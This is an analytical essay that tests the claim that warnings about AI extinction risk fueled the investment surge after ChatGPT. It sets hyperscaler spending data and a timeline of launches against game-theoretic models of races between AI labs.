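# The AI investment surge after ChatGPT and the claim that alarm about AI fed it

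## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, built on a language model that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). More than a million people had tried it within six days, according to Carpenter (2022). In the four years since, spending on AI, the number of companies building it and the pace of new releases have risen steeply. Over the same period, prominent people, including the heads of some of these companies, have warned that AI could end humanity.

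Some critics argue that warnings about AI helped cause the surge, because talk of a technology powerful enough to kill everyone drew founders into the field, advertised the products and persuaded governments that they had to build it first. If so, people who wanted AI to develop more slowly or more safely made it develop faster. To test this claim, it helps to know which warnings the critics mean and how much of the surge they blame on them.

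### The warnings of 2023

Much of the argument is about a letter, a resignation and a one-sentence statement, all from the spring of 2023.

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter" for short, is dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue.

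By 29 March, the letter had more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). The total has since reached 31,810. The early list included some false names. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), someone shared the letter before the embargo ended, and people maliciously added others' names. The institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

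Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023, he said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He added that Google had acted very responsibly. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His main advice was that scientists should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

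The "extinction statement" followed on 30 May, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signers agreed, in one sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had over 350 signers at its release, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Mustafa Suleyman, then running Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI.

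The center's stated aims were to open up discussion and to show how many experts shared the worry. Unlike the pause letter, its statement called for no particular action, so a lab head could sign it and keep training models without contradicting it.

Warnings about AI have continued. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development, and in September Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the critics' case rests mostly on 2023 and the years before it.

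### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that the warnings were a main cause of the surge, which would have come much later or been much smaller without them. The philosopher Émile Torres comes close to this in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), an essay about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at almost any mental task. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up that race than the "doomers", a common and mostly unfriendly word for people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone. Torres even finds it plausible that there would be no race today without them. Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) gives much the same history and expects it to repeat. He argues that the doomers inspired entrepreneurs to build AI and are now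 persuading the US government that AI is all-important, and that the government will respond by building it for the military.

In its weak form, the claim is only that the warnings added something to a surge already under way. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark soon after the extinction statement, called doomsaying "great marketing" but did not suggest that it had started the boom. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that alarmist claims about AI bring the people who make them attention, political power and venture capital. But they make this point in passing, and the 81 papers they reviewed cover how AI might escape human control and how plausible that is, not where the investment came from.

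The two forms of the claim are easy to confuse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus writes that doomers who wanted to slow AI down "have only accelerated it", and later that they "contributed to the growth" of the companies. Evidence for the second statement would not establish the first.

Nearly all the evidence that Torres and Landau-Taylor offer is older than ChatGPT: who went to which conference, who gave DeepMind its early money, and why OpenAI's founders started it in 2015. If they are right about all of it, then old warnings helped to create the labs that later set off the surge. Whether the pause letter moved any money is a separate question, and the answer would not affect the account of the founders. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nothing said in the spring of 2023 can have caused it, so the strong claim has to rest mainly on the earlier warnings.

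### What "alarm" means

Writers also use the word "alarm" for two different effects. One is the demonstration effect, in which a company may invest heavily in AI because its managers have seen what a rival's product can do. The other is the warning effect, in which people may invest or compete because someone has publicly said that AI is dangerous. Only the warning effect bears on the claim.

Google is the standard example. After ChatGPT's release, Google's management feared losing its search business and declared a "code red", which the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz likened to pulling the fire alarm. Three years later, Altman raised an alarm inside OpenAI about Google's Gemini 3 model, as Goldman (2025) reported. Alarm about AI therefore did set off a scramble at Google, but this is no evidence that the extinction statement set one off.

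Many cases mix the effect of warnings with the effect of the technology itself. Hinton became alarmed by watching the systems improve, and an executive who read about him in May 2023 had probably been using ChatGPT for months. It seems fair to count as a warning's effect only what it added to what anyone could learn by using the chatbot. The count also has to exclude the effect of ordinary hype. Marcus complains partly that doomers proclaimed that language models would soon change the world, but sales departments were promising the same thing without mentioning extinction.

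Warnings about AI might have sped up investment in four ways. Founders who came to believe that AI was dangerous may have started labs to build it more safely than others would. Buyers may have taken talk of extinction as proof that the product was powerful and worried about being left behind. Investors may have read the warnings as a sign of how large the winners' profits would be. Governments may have decided that they had to have anything so dangerous before a rival did.

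### Why "this will backfire" needs evidence

The economist Albert Hirschman traced two centuries of arguments like this one in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). In an earlier lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), he set out the core argument and called it the perversity thesis, the idea that an attempt to push society in one direction will move it in the opposite one. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy. Critics of the English Poor Laws complained that relief for the poor produced more poor people, and Charles Murray wrote almost the same sentence about American welfare in 1984.

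Hirschman thought the argument was popular for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. It is simple, and it is devastating if correct. It also lets critics feel cleverer than the reformers without having to attack the reformers' goal, which may be popular. He wrote mainly about conservatives, but he noted that any group out of power will use it.

The AI debate supports him fairly well, because people make the argument in both directions. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips in bulk to AI companies. In January 2026 he complained about end-of-the-world messaging and said "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", as TechSpot reported. That spring he said again that apocalyptic predictions would backfire, according to Ma (2026). The critics say warnings brought money in and Huang says they keep it out, so they cannot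 both be right about the overall effect on investment. Both sides think the people giving the warnings are defeating their own purpose.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen, but he thought they were much rarer than people claim and that a side effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. Compulsory seatbelts may make some drivers careless and so cause a few accidents, but they are unlikely to increase total deaths. Similarly, the warnings may have drawn some money into AI and still, on balance, have slowed it down. The weak claim can therefore be true even if there was no perverse effect overall.

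It is less clear how far his skepticism applies to AI. He expected perverse effects to be rare because policymakers repeat similar actions and learn to correct their mistakes, but the spring of 2023 can't be repeated. Landau-Taylor also says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the early AI-risk movement whether publicity might speed up the research they feared. He recalls that both already knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, yet the campaign went ahead. If Landau-Taylor remembers this correctly, people saw the danger in advance and no correction followed.

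So Hirschman's work is more a reason to check the claim than to disbelieve it. He did such checking himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform that aimed to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, landlords responded by evicting the tenants. Hirschman grew suspicious of how automatically people repeated this, went through the historical record, and concluded that they had defamed a law that had several useful results.

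### Three tests

The most basic test is whether the warning came before what it is said to have caused. Google's code red preceded the pause letter by about three months, and the institute wrote in the letter that labs were already in an "out-of-control race". The 2023 warnings could therefore have added to the race but not started it. Coming first does not show that a warning had any effect, though. Torres points out that Musk signed the pause letter and announced xAI four months later. That sequence fits a demonstration effect as well as a warning effect, because ChatGPT came before both the letter and xAI.

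There should also be a record of people acting because of a warning, such as a founder's emails from the time, an investor's memo, or a minister's request for money that cites the extinction statement. Recollections are weaker evidence. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres relies on this remark but grants that Altman was partly trolling.

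The motives of the people giving the warnings do not help test the claim. Popular Science quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the extinction statement "self-serving hype". Calo believes that most of the signers were sincere. Either could be right, whether or not the statement led a single customer or investor to act differently. Staff at the Future of Life Institute answered the charge that its letter fueled hype by arguing that AGI might really be near, but that does not show whether saying so would attract money.

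The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened if nobody had given the warnings. Without those of 2023, a great deal would still have been there, including ChatGPT, its users and Google's fright. The effect of removing the older warnings is much harder to judge. Torres writes that without a conference series Yudkowsky co-founded, DeepMind might never have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". If DeepMind had started two years late, the surge might have changed only slightly, but without DeepMind there might also have been no OpenAI. The weak claim requires only that some of the money and effort would have been missing without the warnings, while the strong claim requires that most of it would have been missing or would have arrived years later.

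## How large was the surge after ChatGPT, and what set it off?

The surge is easiest to measure in capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets. For the companies at the center of the AI boom, those are now mostly data centers and the chips inside them. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $159 billion in capex in 2022 and plan to spend at least $720 billion in 2026.

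### Spending from 2022 to 2027

Charles Fitzgerald has added up these figures for a decade on his blog, Platformonomics. The table's spending figures come from his annual reviews, *Follow the CAPEX* (2023, 2024 and 2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The plans for 2026 come from his October update, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). He added Meta to his list later than the others, so its 2022 figure comes from the company itself.

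| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67.5 | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Google | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 | 170 |
| Total | 159 | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

The four companies together spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT was the industry's main topic all year. Their spending then rose by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and the plans for 2026 imply a rise of about 75%.

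According to Fitzgerald, they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is more than they spent in all of 2023. Since the start of 2023, they have spent about $1.3 trillion, nearly two thirds of all their capex this century.

The research group Epoch AI measured the growth from the companies' regulatory filings, adding Oracle to the list. It found that capex grew by 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars. For the same five companies, the chart publisher Voronoi gives $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025.

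Epoch calculated that the five would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held. Analysts and the companies themselves expected less at the time. In January the guidance from Fitzgerald's four came to a little over $640 billion, but by October it had risen enough that the total, including Oracle, should be close to the trend.

Other forecasters have also raised their numbers. In May 2026 the market research firm TrendForce expected nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $830 billion that year, according to its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). By October it had raised that forecast to $957 billion and expected more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Forecasts for 2027 that leave out the Chinese companies are lower. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*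 gives about $1.1 trillion, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in his forecast will probably spend a trillion dollars.

Higher prices explain only part of the growth. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending for 2026 to the rising cost of components. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compared the four companies' plans for 2026, then about $650 billion, with all business investment in the United States, which was running at $4.3 trillion a year. The same companies had spent $31 billion a decade earlier.

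For most of this period, the hyperscalers could pay for their capital spending out of what their existing businesses earned. But cash capex has been growing by about 70% a year and cash from operations by only 23%, and Epoch AI calculated that on these trends the two would meet around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will keep doing so through 2027 and will rely more on debt and leases. So for the first three years, the spending depended mainly on persuading the managers of a few very profitable companies, though outside lenders matter more now than they did in 2023.

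### Why other totals differ

Careful estimates for the same year can differ widely. Fitzgerald's 2025 total for his four companies is $416 billion, while Bloomberg's count for the same four, which Axios used, was $359 billion. Finance leases, which are a way of buying servers on credit, explain a good part of the gap. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of equipment this way in 2025, which a count of cash payments leaves out. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, which probably explains much of the rest.

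The companies also define capital spending differently. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's figure on its earnings calls includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet, Google's parent, and Oracle count only cash payments. Amazon's finance chief gave its capital spending for 2022 as $59 billion, according to S&P Global (2023), against Fitzgerald's $67.5 billion. Because of these differences, Epoch used the companies' filings to calculate the same measure for each one.

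The total also depends on which companies are counted. Synergy Research Group counted $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025, CIO Dive reported, while Fitzgerald's numbers imply about $114 billion. Fitzgerald objects that Synergy applies the term "hyperscaler" too broadly, to 21 companies.

None of these totals measures AI spending specifically. Amazon also builds warehouses, and nearly $40 billion of its 2025 capex went to businesses other than its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). On the other hand, Microsoft rents billions of dollars of computing power from smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which counts as an operating expense rather than capex. Meta has put its Louisiana data centers into a separate company, of which it owns 20%. I would not treat any single year's total as accurate to within about 10%.

 

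The trend is much more reliable than the amounts, because all of these series are flat or slightly down in 2023 and rise steeply afterwards.

### New companies

Money also went into new labs. The table lists the best-known companies that started training large general models after ChatGPT came out.

| Company | Base | Started | First large funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | March 2023 | Over $1 billion, February 2024 |
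| xAI | United States | March 2023 | $6 billion, May 2024 |
| Baichuan | Beijing | April 2023 | $300 million, October 2023 |
| Mistral AI | Paris | April 2023 | €105 million, June 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | July 2023 | None at first; the hedge fund High-Flyer paid |
| Safe Superintelligence | United States and Israel | June 2024 | $1 billion, September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | San Francisco | February 2025 | About $2 billion, July 2025 |

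Five of the seven started between March and July 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out in the same months, so the dates alone fit either explanation. But the letter did not prompt Musk to start xAI, because he had incorporated the company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter.

Some of the surge went to labs founded before ChatGPT's release. Inflection AI started in early 2022 and raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Zhipu and MiniMax, in China, were also older than ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised $580 million in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so investors were already willing to put hundreds of millions of dollars into a frontier lab. Rounds of a billion dollars or more became much more common after the release.

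### Six months in order

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. By the time Grant and Metz reported the "code red" three weeks later, Google had reassigned teams from several departments to build and release new AI products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later denied having called a code red, as Platformonomics notes, but the products still came out quickly.

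Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019, when it invested $1 billion. On 23 January 2023 it announced a further investment of several billion dollars over several years. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, at first for selected testers, and the next day Microsoft showed a new version of its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted to make Google dance. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

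Other companies followed within weeks. Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers on 24 February, and someone soon leaked it to the public. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened access to its chatbot Claude. Baidu, China's largest search company, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March, and Google let the public in Britain and the United States try Bard on 21 March.

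The pause letter bears the date of the following day. Hinton announced his departure from Google on 1 May.

On 24 May Nvidia forecast sales of about $11 billion for the quarter ending in July, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. Huang attributed this to companies racing to put generative AI into their products. The forecast, which came six days before the extinction statement, was the first hard evidence that the excitement had turned into very large orders for chips.

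### What the order can settle

Google's code red, Microsoft's investment and all the launches from Bard to Ernie Bot came before the pause letter, so the warnings of spring 2023 cannot have caused them. The extinction statement cannot have caused the demand behind Nvidia's forecast either. The pause letter had been public for about eight weeks by then and might have prompted some of Nvidia's orders, but with ChatGPT and GPT-4 already on sale, it would be strange if companies bought chips to train large models because of a call to stop training them.

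This is a fairly strong result, but it covers only the opening moves and leaves the older warnings untouched.

Most of the money came later, and the order of events is much less help in explaining it, because managers had seen both the chatbots and the warnings by the time capex began to rise. Epoch's growth rate starts in the second quarter of 2023, but Epoch chose that quarter to match the release of GPT-4, so it is not independent evidence of when the rise began. The quarterly figures suggest that the companies started at different times. In the third quarter of 2023, Microsoft's capex was up 70% on a year earlier and Google's was up 11%, while Amazon's was down 19%, according to Platformonomics' *TGIF #28* (2023). A year later, all four companies were raising their spending by 21% to 44%, as Struta (2024) found.

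Capex also comes well after the decisions that cause it, because a company has to find land and power, get permits, build, and wait for chips in high demand. Platformonomics says that the spending of 2024 had been in process for years, and guesses that Microsoft sped up in late 2022. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up its building in earnest. Money spent in early 2024 may therefore result from a decision made in January 2023, before the pause letter, or that summer, after it, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much belongs to each period.

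Comparing the companies helps a little in identifying the cause of the surge. They all heard the same warnings at about the same time, but ChatGPT affected their businesses differently. Microsoft, which ran ChatGPT in its own data centers and had to serve its users, raised capital spending by 45% in 2023. Google raised its spending by 2%, and Amazon and Meta cut theirs. If talk of extinction had been the main cause, it is hard to see why it would have moved Microsoft so much more than the others.

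Part of this pattern has other explanations. Amazon had overbuilt its warehouses during the pandemic and was still cutting back, which makes it hard to tell from its spending what its managers thought about AI. But AWS also spent 10% less on infrastructure in 2023, its first decline ever, while Amazon talked constantly about generative AI. Platformonomics suspects that AWS had trouble getting started and dealing with Nvidia. If so, Amazon wanted to spend more but couldn't, and the comparison with Microsoft partly reflects which company had the chips. The comparison still points toward the demonstration effect, but less strongly than the percentages alone do.

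### What the companies said was driving them

Companies gave commercial reasons at the time. Microsoft had hundreds of millions of monthly users to serve, and in June 2023 it sent its finance and technology chiefs to prepare Wall Street for much higher spending. It told investors that a shortage of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, was a risk to its business. Google was defending search, which brought in most of its profits, though it played down the threat in public. Amazon said it would build in 2024 mainly to support generative AI, but also to open cloud data centers in new regions.

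By early 2025 the emphasis had moved to demand and staying ahead. Microsoft pointed to signed customer contracts. Zuckerberg argued that Meta needed the spending to secure its lead in AI and to build the technology into its social networks, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. The same article describes Stargate, a project in which OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others said they would put $100 billion into data centers immediately and $500 billion over time. Its stated purpose was to support the development of artificial general intelligence, so in this case the backers named the technology that the warnings were about.

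Much of this spending rests on the belief that labs can expect more capable models if they train larger ones on more chips. If that is right, a company that stops buying chips falls behind even if its researchers are as good as anyone's. Platformonomics treats the growth of capex and the debate about scaling as practically one subject.

*Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy* (Angelo, 2026) reports two Wall Street analysts' differing accounts of the new plans in February 2026. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought the companies were building to meet orders they already had. Brent Thill of Jefferies called it a game of leapfrog in which the companies worried only about doing too little, and added that they could always sell spare capacity to someone else, including governments. The two accounts are compatible, but customers' orders have little to do with anyone's warnings.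 A fear of doing too little could come from watching a rival's product or, in principle, from hearing that AI will be powerful enough to end the world.

Companies have since justified the spending mainly by pointing to revenue. Reporting on the third quarter of 2026, Amazon told investors it believed AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. It said that customers who buy AI also buy more ordinary cloud computing. Meta acknowledged that Muse, its AI agent, is expensive to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) also described strong demand for AI and enormous spending on it in that round of results.

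Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) when it reports its earnings, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter.

Executives talking to shareholders will give commercial reasons whatever their actual motives, so their silence about superintelligence is weak evidence that it didn't motivate them. Still, the users, orders and cloud revenue are real, and they are large enough to explain a lot of building without the warnings. The orders deserve some suspicion because they are partly circular. Luria noted that Microsoft's backlog had doubled because of OpenAI, which has to raise much of the money it will use to pay Microsoft. If the warnings helped OpenAI raise that money, their effect would appear in Microsoft's accounts as customer demand.

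Microsoft's spending also shows how much a single business relationship can matter. In late 2024, while renegotiating its exclusive deal with OpenAI, Microsoft slowed construction, gave up large data center leases and told investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Platformonomics still has no firm explanation for the episode. No public warning about AI suddenly became more or less influential in those months, so the negotiation seems a much more likely cause than alarm about AI.

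### From one code red to the next

The rivalry of early 2023 continued into 2024. On 15 February 2024, Google announced its model Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI showed its video generator Sora within hours of each other. That May, OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Companies choose such dates partly for publicity, but they do watch each other closely.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was responding to pressure from Google, rather than the reverse. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) recounts that Altman declared a "code red" of his own in early December because Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks. He moved staff to ChatGPT from other planned products, reportedly including advertising and shopping tools. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks.

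Qi offers a mathematical account of why rivals release early. Two companies are each developing a model that improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If a company releases at time *t*, its profit is

*e*^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × *s*

where *q*(*t*) is the quality of the model by then, *v* is what customers will pay for that quality, *s* is the company's share of the market, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts future money. A company with no rival waits until another month of work would add less to the product's value than the delay costs. With a rival, whoever goes first gets a share α, which is more than half. Each company would like to go just before the other, and this pushes the first release earlier and earlier, until leading is worth no more than letting the rival go first and coming out later with something better.

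Competition can bring a release forward considerably. Suppose quality approaches its ceiling at a rate of 1 per year, the discount rate is 10%, and the first mover gets 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a company with no rivals would wait about 29 months and release a model at 91% of its possible quality. With one rival, the first release would come after less than nine months, at about 51% of possible quality.

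In Qi's model, competition alone can produce a rush, without any public statements about danger, so a rush is not by itself evidence that warnings had an effect. But the model fits ChatGPT and Google rather badly. It assumes that once one company has released, the other has permanently lost the larger share and has no more reason to hurry, so it waits as long as a company with no rival would. Google instead hurried because it was already behind, and OpenAI did the same three years later. A better model would probably include many successive releases and let users switch at any time, so that a company loses more customers with every month it stays behind. Each new product would then give every other company another reason to speed up, whether or not anyone was issuing warnings.

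## When does publicizing a danger speed up the thing warned about?

A warning could still add to a race between companies by drawing in more competitors or making the prize look bigger. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied the usual terms for this problem. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An attention hazard is one that comes merely from pointing to a potent idea, even one that is already public.

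Bostrom argued that an attacker has countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one. A government that constantly talks about defending against viruses suggests to its enemies that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. He did not think silence was an easy solution, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often convince people that it is valuable.

He classed proof that something can be done separately, as an idea hazard. Once people have seen a nuclear bomb work, they are more likely to try to build one. ChatGPT had this kind of demonstration effect on Google.

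Attention hazard probably shrinks as a subject becomes famous. Bostrom warned that repeating a public idea can still do harm by making it more prominent, but an idea can only become so prominent. By the spring of 2023, the large technology companies were already focused on AI. Fifteen years earlier, very few investors were, and a warning could have done much more to draw their attention to it.

### Two messages in one warning

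Anyone who says that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI will be extremely powerful. A listener can conclude that the power is a reason to hurry, that the danger is a reason to slow down, or both. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper, considers a possible race between states to build superintelligence. It argues that the assumptions that might motivate such a race, above all that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

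A small game helps to show which message wins. Suppose that two labs each decide whether to develop AI fast or slowly, and that each lab's payoff is

P(win) × *V* − P(disaster) × *D*

where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is what the lab would lose in a disaster. If both labs choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast lab beats a slow one 90% of the time. The chance of disaster is 20% if both labs are fast, 15% if one is, and 2% if neither is, and a disaster hurts both labs whoever causes it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce turns up in more serious models too.

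With *V* = 100 and *D* = 500, one lab's payoffs are:

| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is slow | 40 | −65 |
| Lab is fast | 15 | −50 |

For example, a fast lab with a slow rival gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.15 × 500 = 15, but would get 40 by slowing down. If the rival is fast, a slow lab gets −65 and would do better to speed up. Each lab's best choice is to copy the other, so "both slow" and "both fast" are stable, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its speed alone. Both labs prefer the slow outcome by a wide margin, but doubt about each other keeps them from it.

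Katja Grace (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that people racing does not establish that racing is good for them, even selfishly.

Now suppose that a warning changes what the labs believe about *V* and *D*.

| | Both slow | Fast, rival slow | Slow, rival fast | Both fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only *D* doubles | 30 | −60 | −140 | −150 | Slow, whatever the rival does |
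| Only *V* doubles | 90 | 105 | −55 | 0 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| Both double | 80 | 30 | −130 | −100 | Copy the rival, as before |

If the labs hear only that AI is more dangerous, the race stops. If they hear only that AI is more valuable, both go fast and end up with 0 each, when they could have had 90 each by going slowly. If the two messages raise *D* and *V* by the same proportion, the labs' choices don't change, because they depend only on the ratio of *D* to *V*. A lab should always go slowly if *D* is more than 8 times *V*, and always go fast if *D* is less than about 3.1 times *V*. Between those values, it should copy its rival.

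So a warning's effect depends heavily on what the audience already believed. By May 2023 Google's managers already largely knew that AI was valuable, so what they learned from the extinction statement was mostly about *D*. An investor who had never taken AI seriously would have learned about both AI's value and *D*. This suggests that early warnings were more likely to speed things up than late ones, but the difference is smaller than it might seem, because a manager who saw AI only as a threat to web search could still have learned from talk of extinction that AI was worth much more than the search business.

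It also matters who is persuaded. Suppose one lab accepts the warning and puts *D* at 1,000, while its rival still puts it at 500. The persuaded lab will go slowly whatever its rival does, and the rival, seeing this, will go slowly too. But if the rival thinks the danger is overblown and puts *D* at 250, it will go fast regardless. The warning will then have moved the more careful lab out of the front of the race and left the less careful one there.

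### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar three-part pattern in a much richer model. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily in the background. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint can each be stable. When the risk is high, restraint can be stable but racing can't. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

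*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to states. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and calculates how bad the catastrophe must be before a state would rather pause. It then cites the pause letter and the extinction statement as evidence that people increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful, a view that would make a moratorium more likely.

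That argument addresses only one of the two messages. In their model, a bigger advantage for the winner leaves less room for a pause, but they do not consider whether the same warnings made that advantage look bigger. It may also be relevant that two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster does not deter labs. If a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, the harm cancels out when a lab compares coming first with coming second, so only the prize affects its choice. A worse disaster does not change what the labs do, but it enlarges the "suicide region", Tan's term for the cases where labs go ahead even though they should expect to lose by it.

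The two-lab game can reproduce Tan's result if one number changes. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% whenever at least one lab is fast, so that a lab slowing down alone makes nobody safer. With *V* at 100, a lab with a fast rival is 40 points better off going fast, however large *D* is. But a lab with a slow rival still does better by going slowly, so shared disaster makes a race hard to stop once it has started but doesn't make it inevitable.

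Tan draws much the same distinction when discussing *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. They found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, but their game takes place before the race begins. In Tan's game, the rival is already accelerating at the start.

For the warnings of 2023, the relevant case is the one in which labs are already racing. Much then depends on whether a lab that slows down alone reduces the danger, and the models offer only modest support for the idea that it does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) calculates that when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, which produces much less safety than a rule binding every lab would.

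### More racers

A warning could also speed up a race by adding competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

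A team values building a working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival building a working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Since winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, the gain is *s* × *e* × ε/μ. The cost is only ε/*n*, because the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

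*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams leaves the benefit of cutting corners unchanged but makes each team less likely to bear the cost, so all of them cut more.

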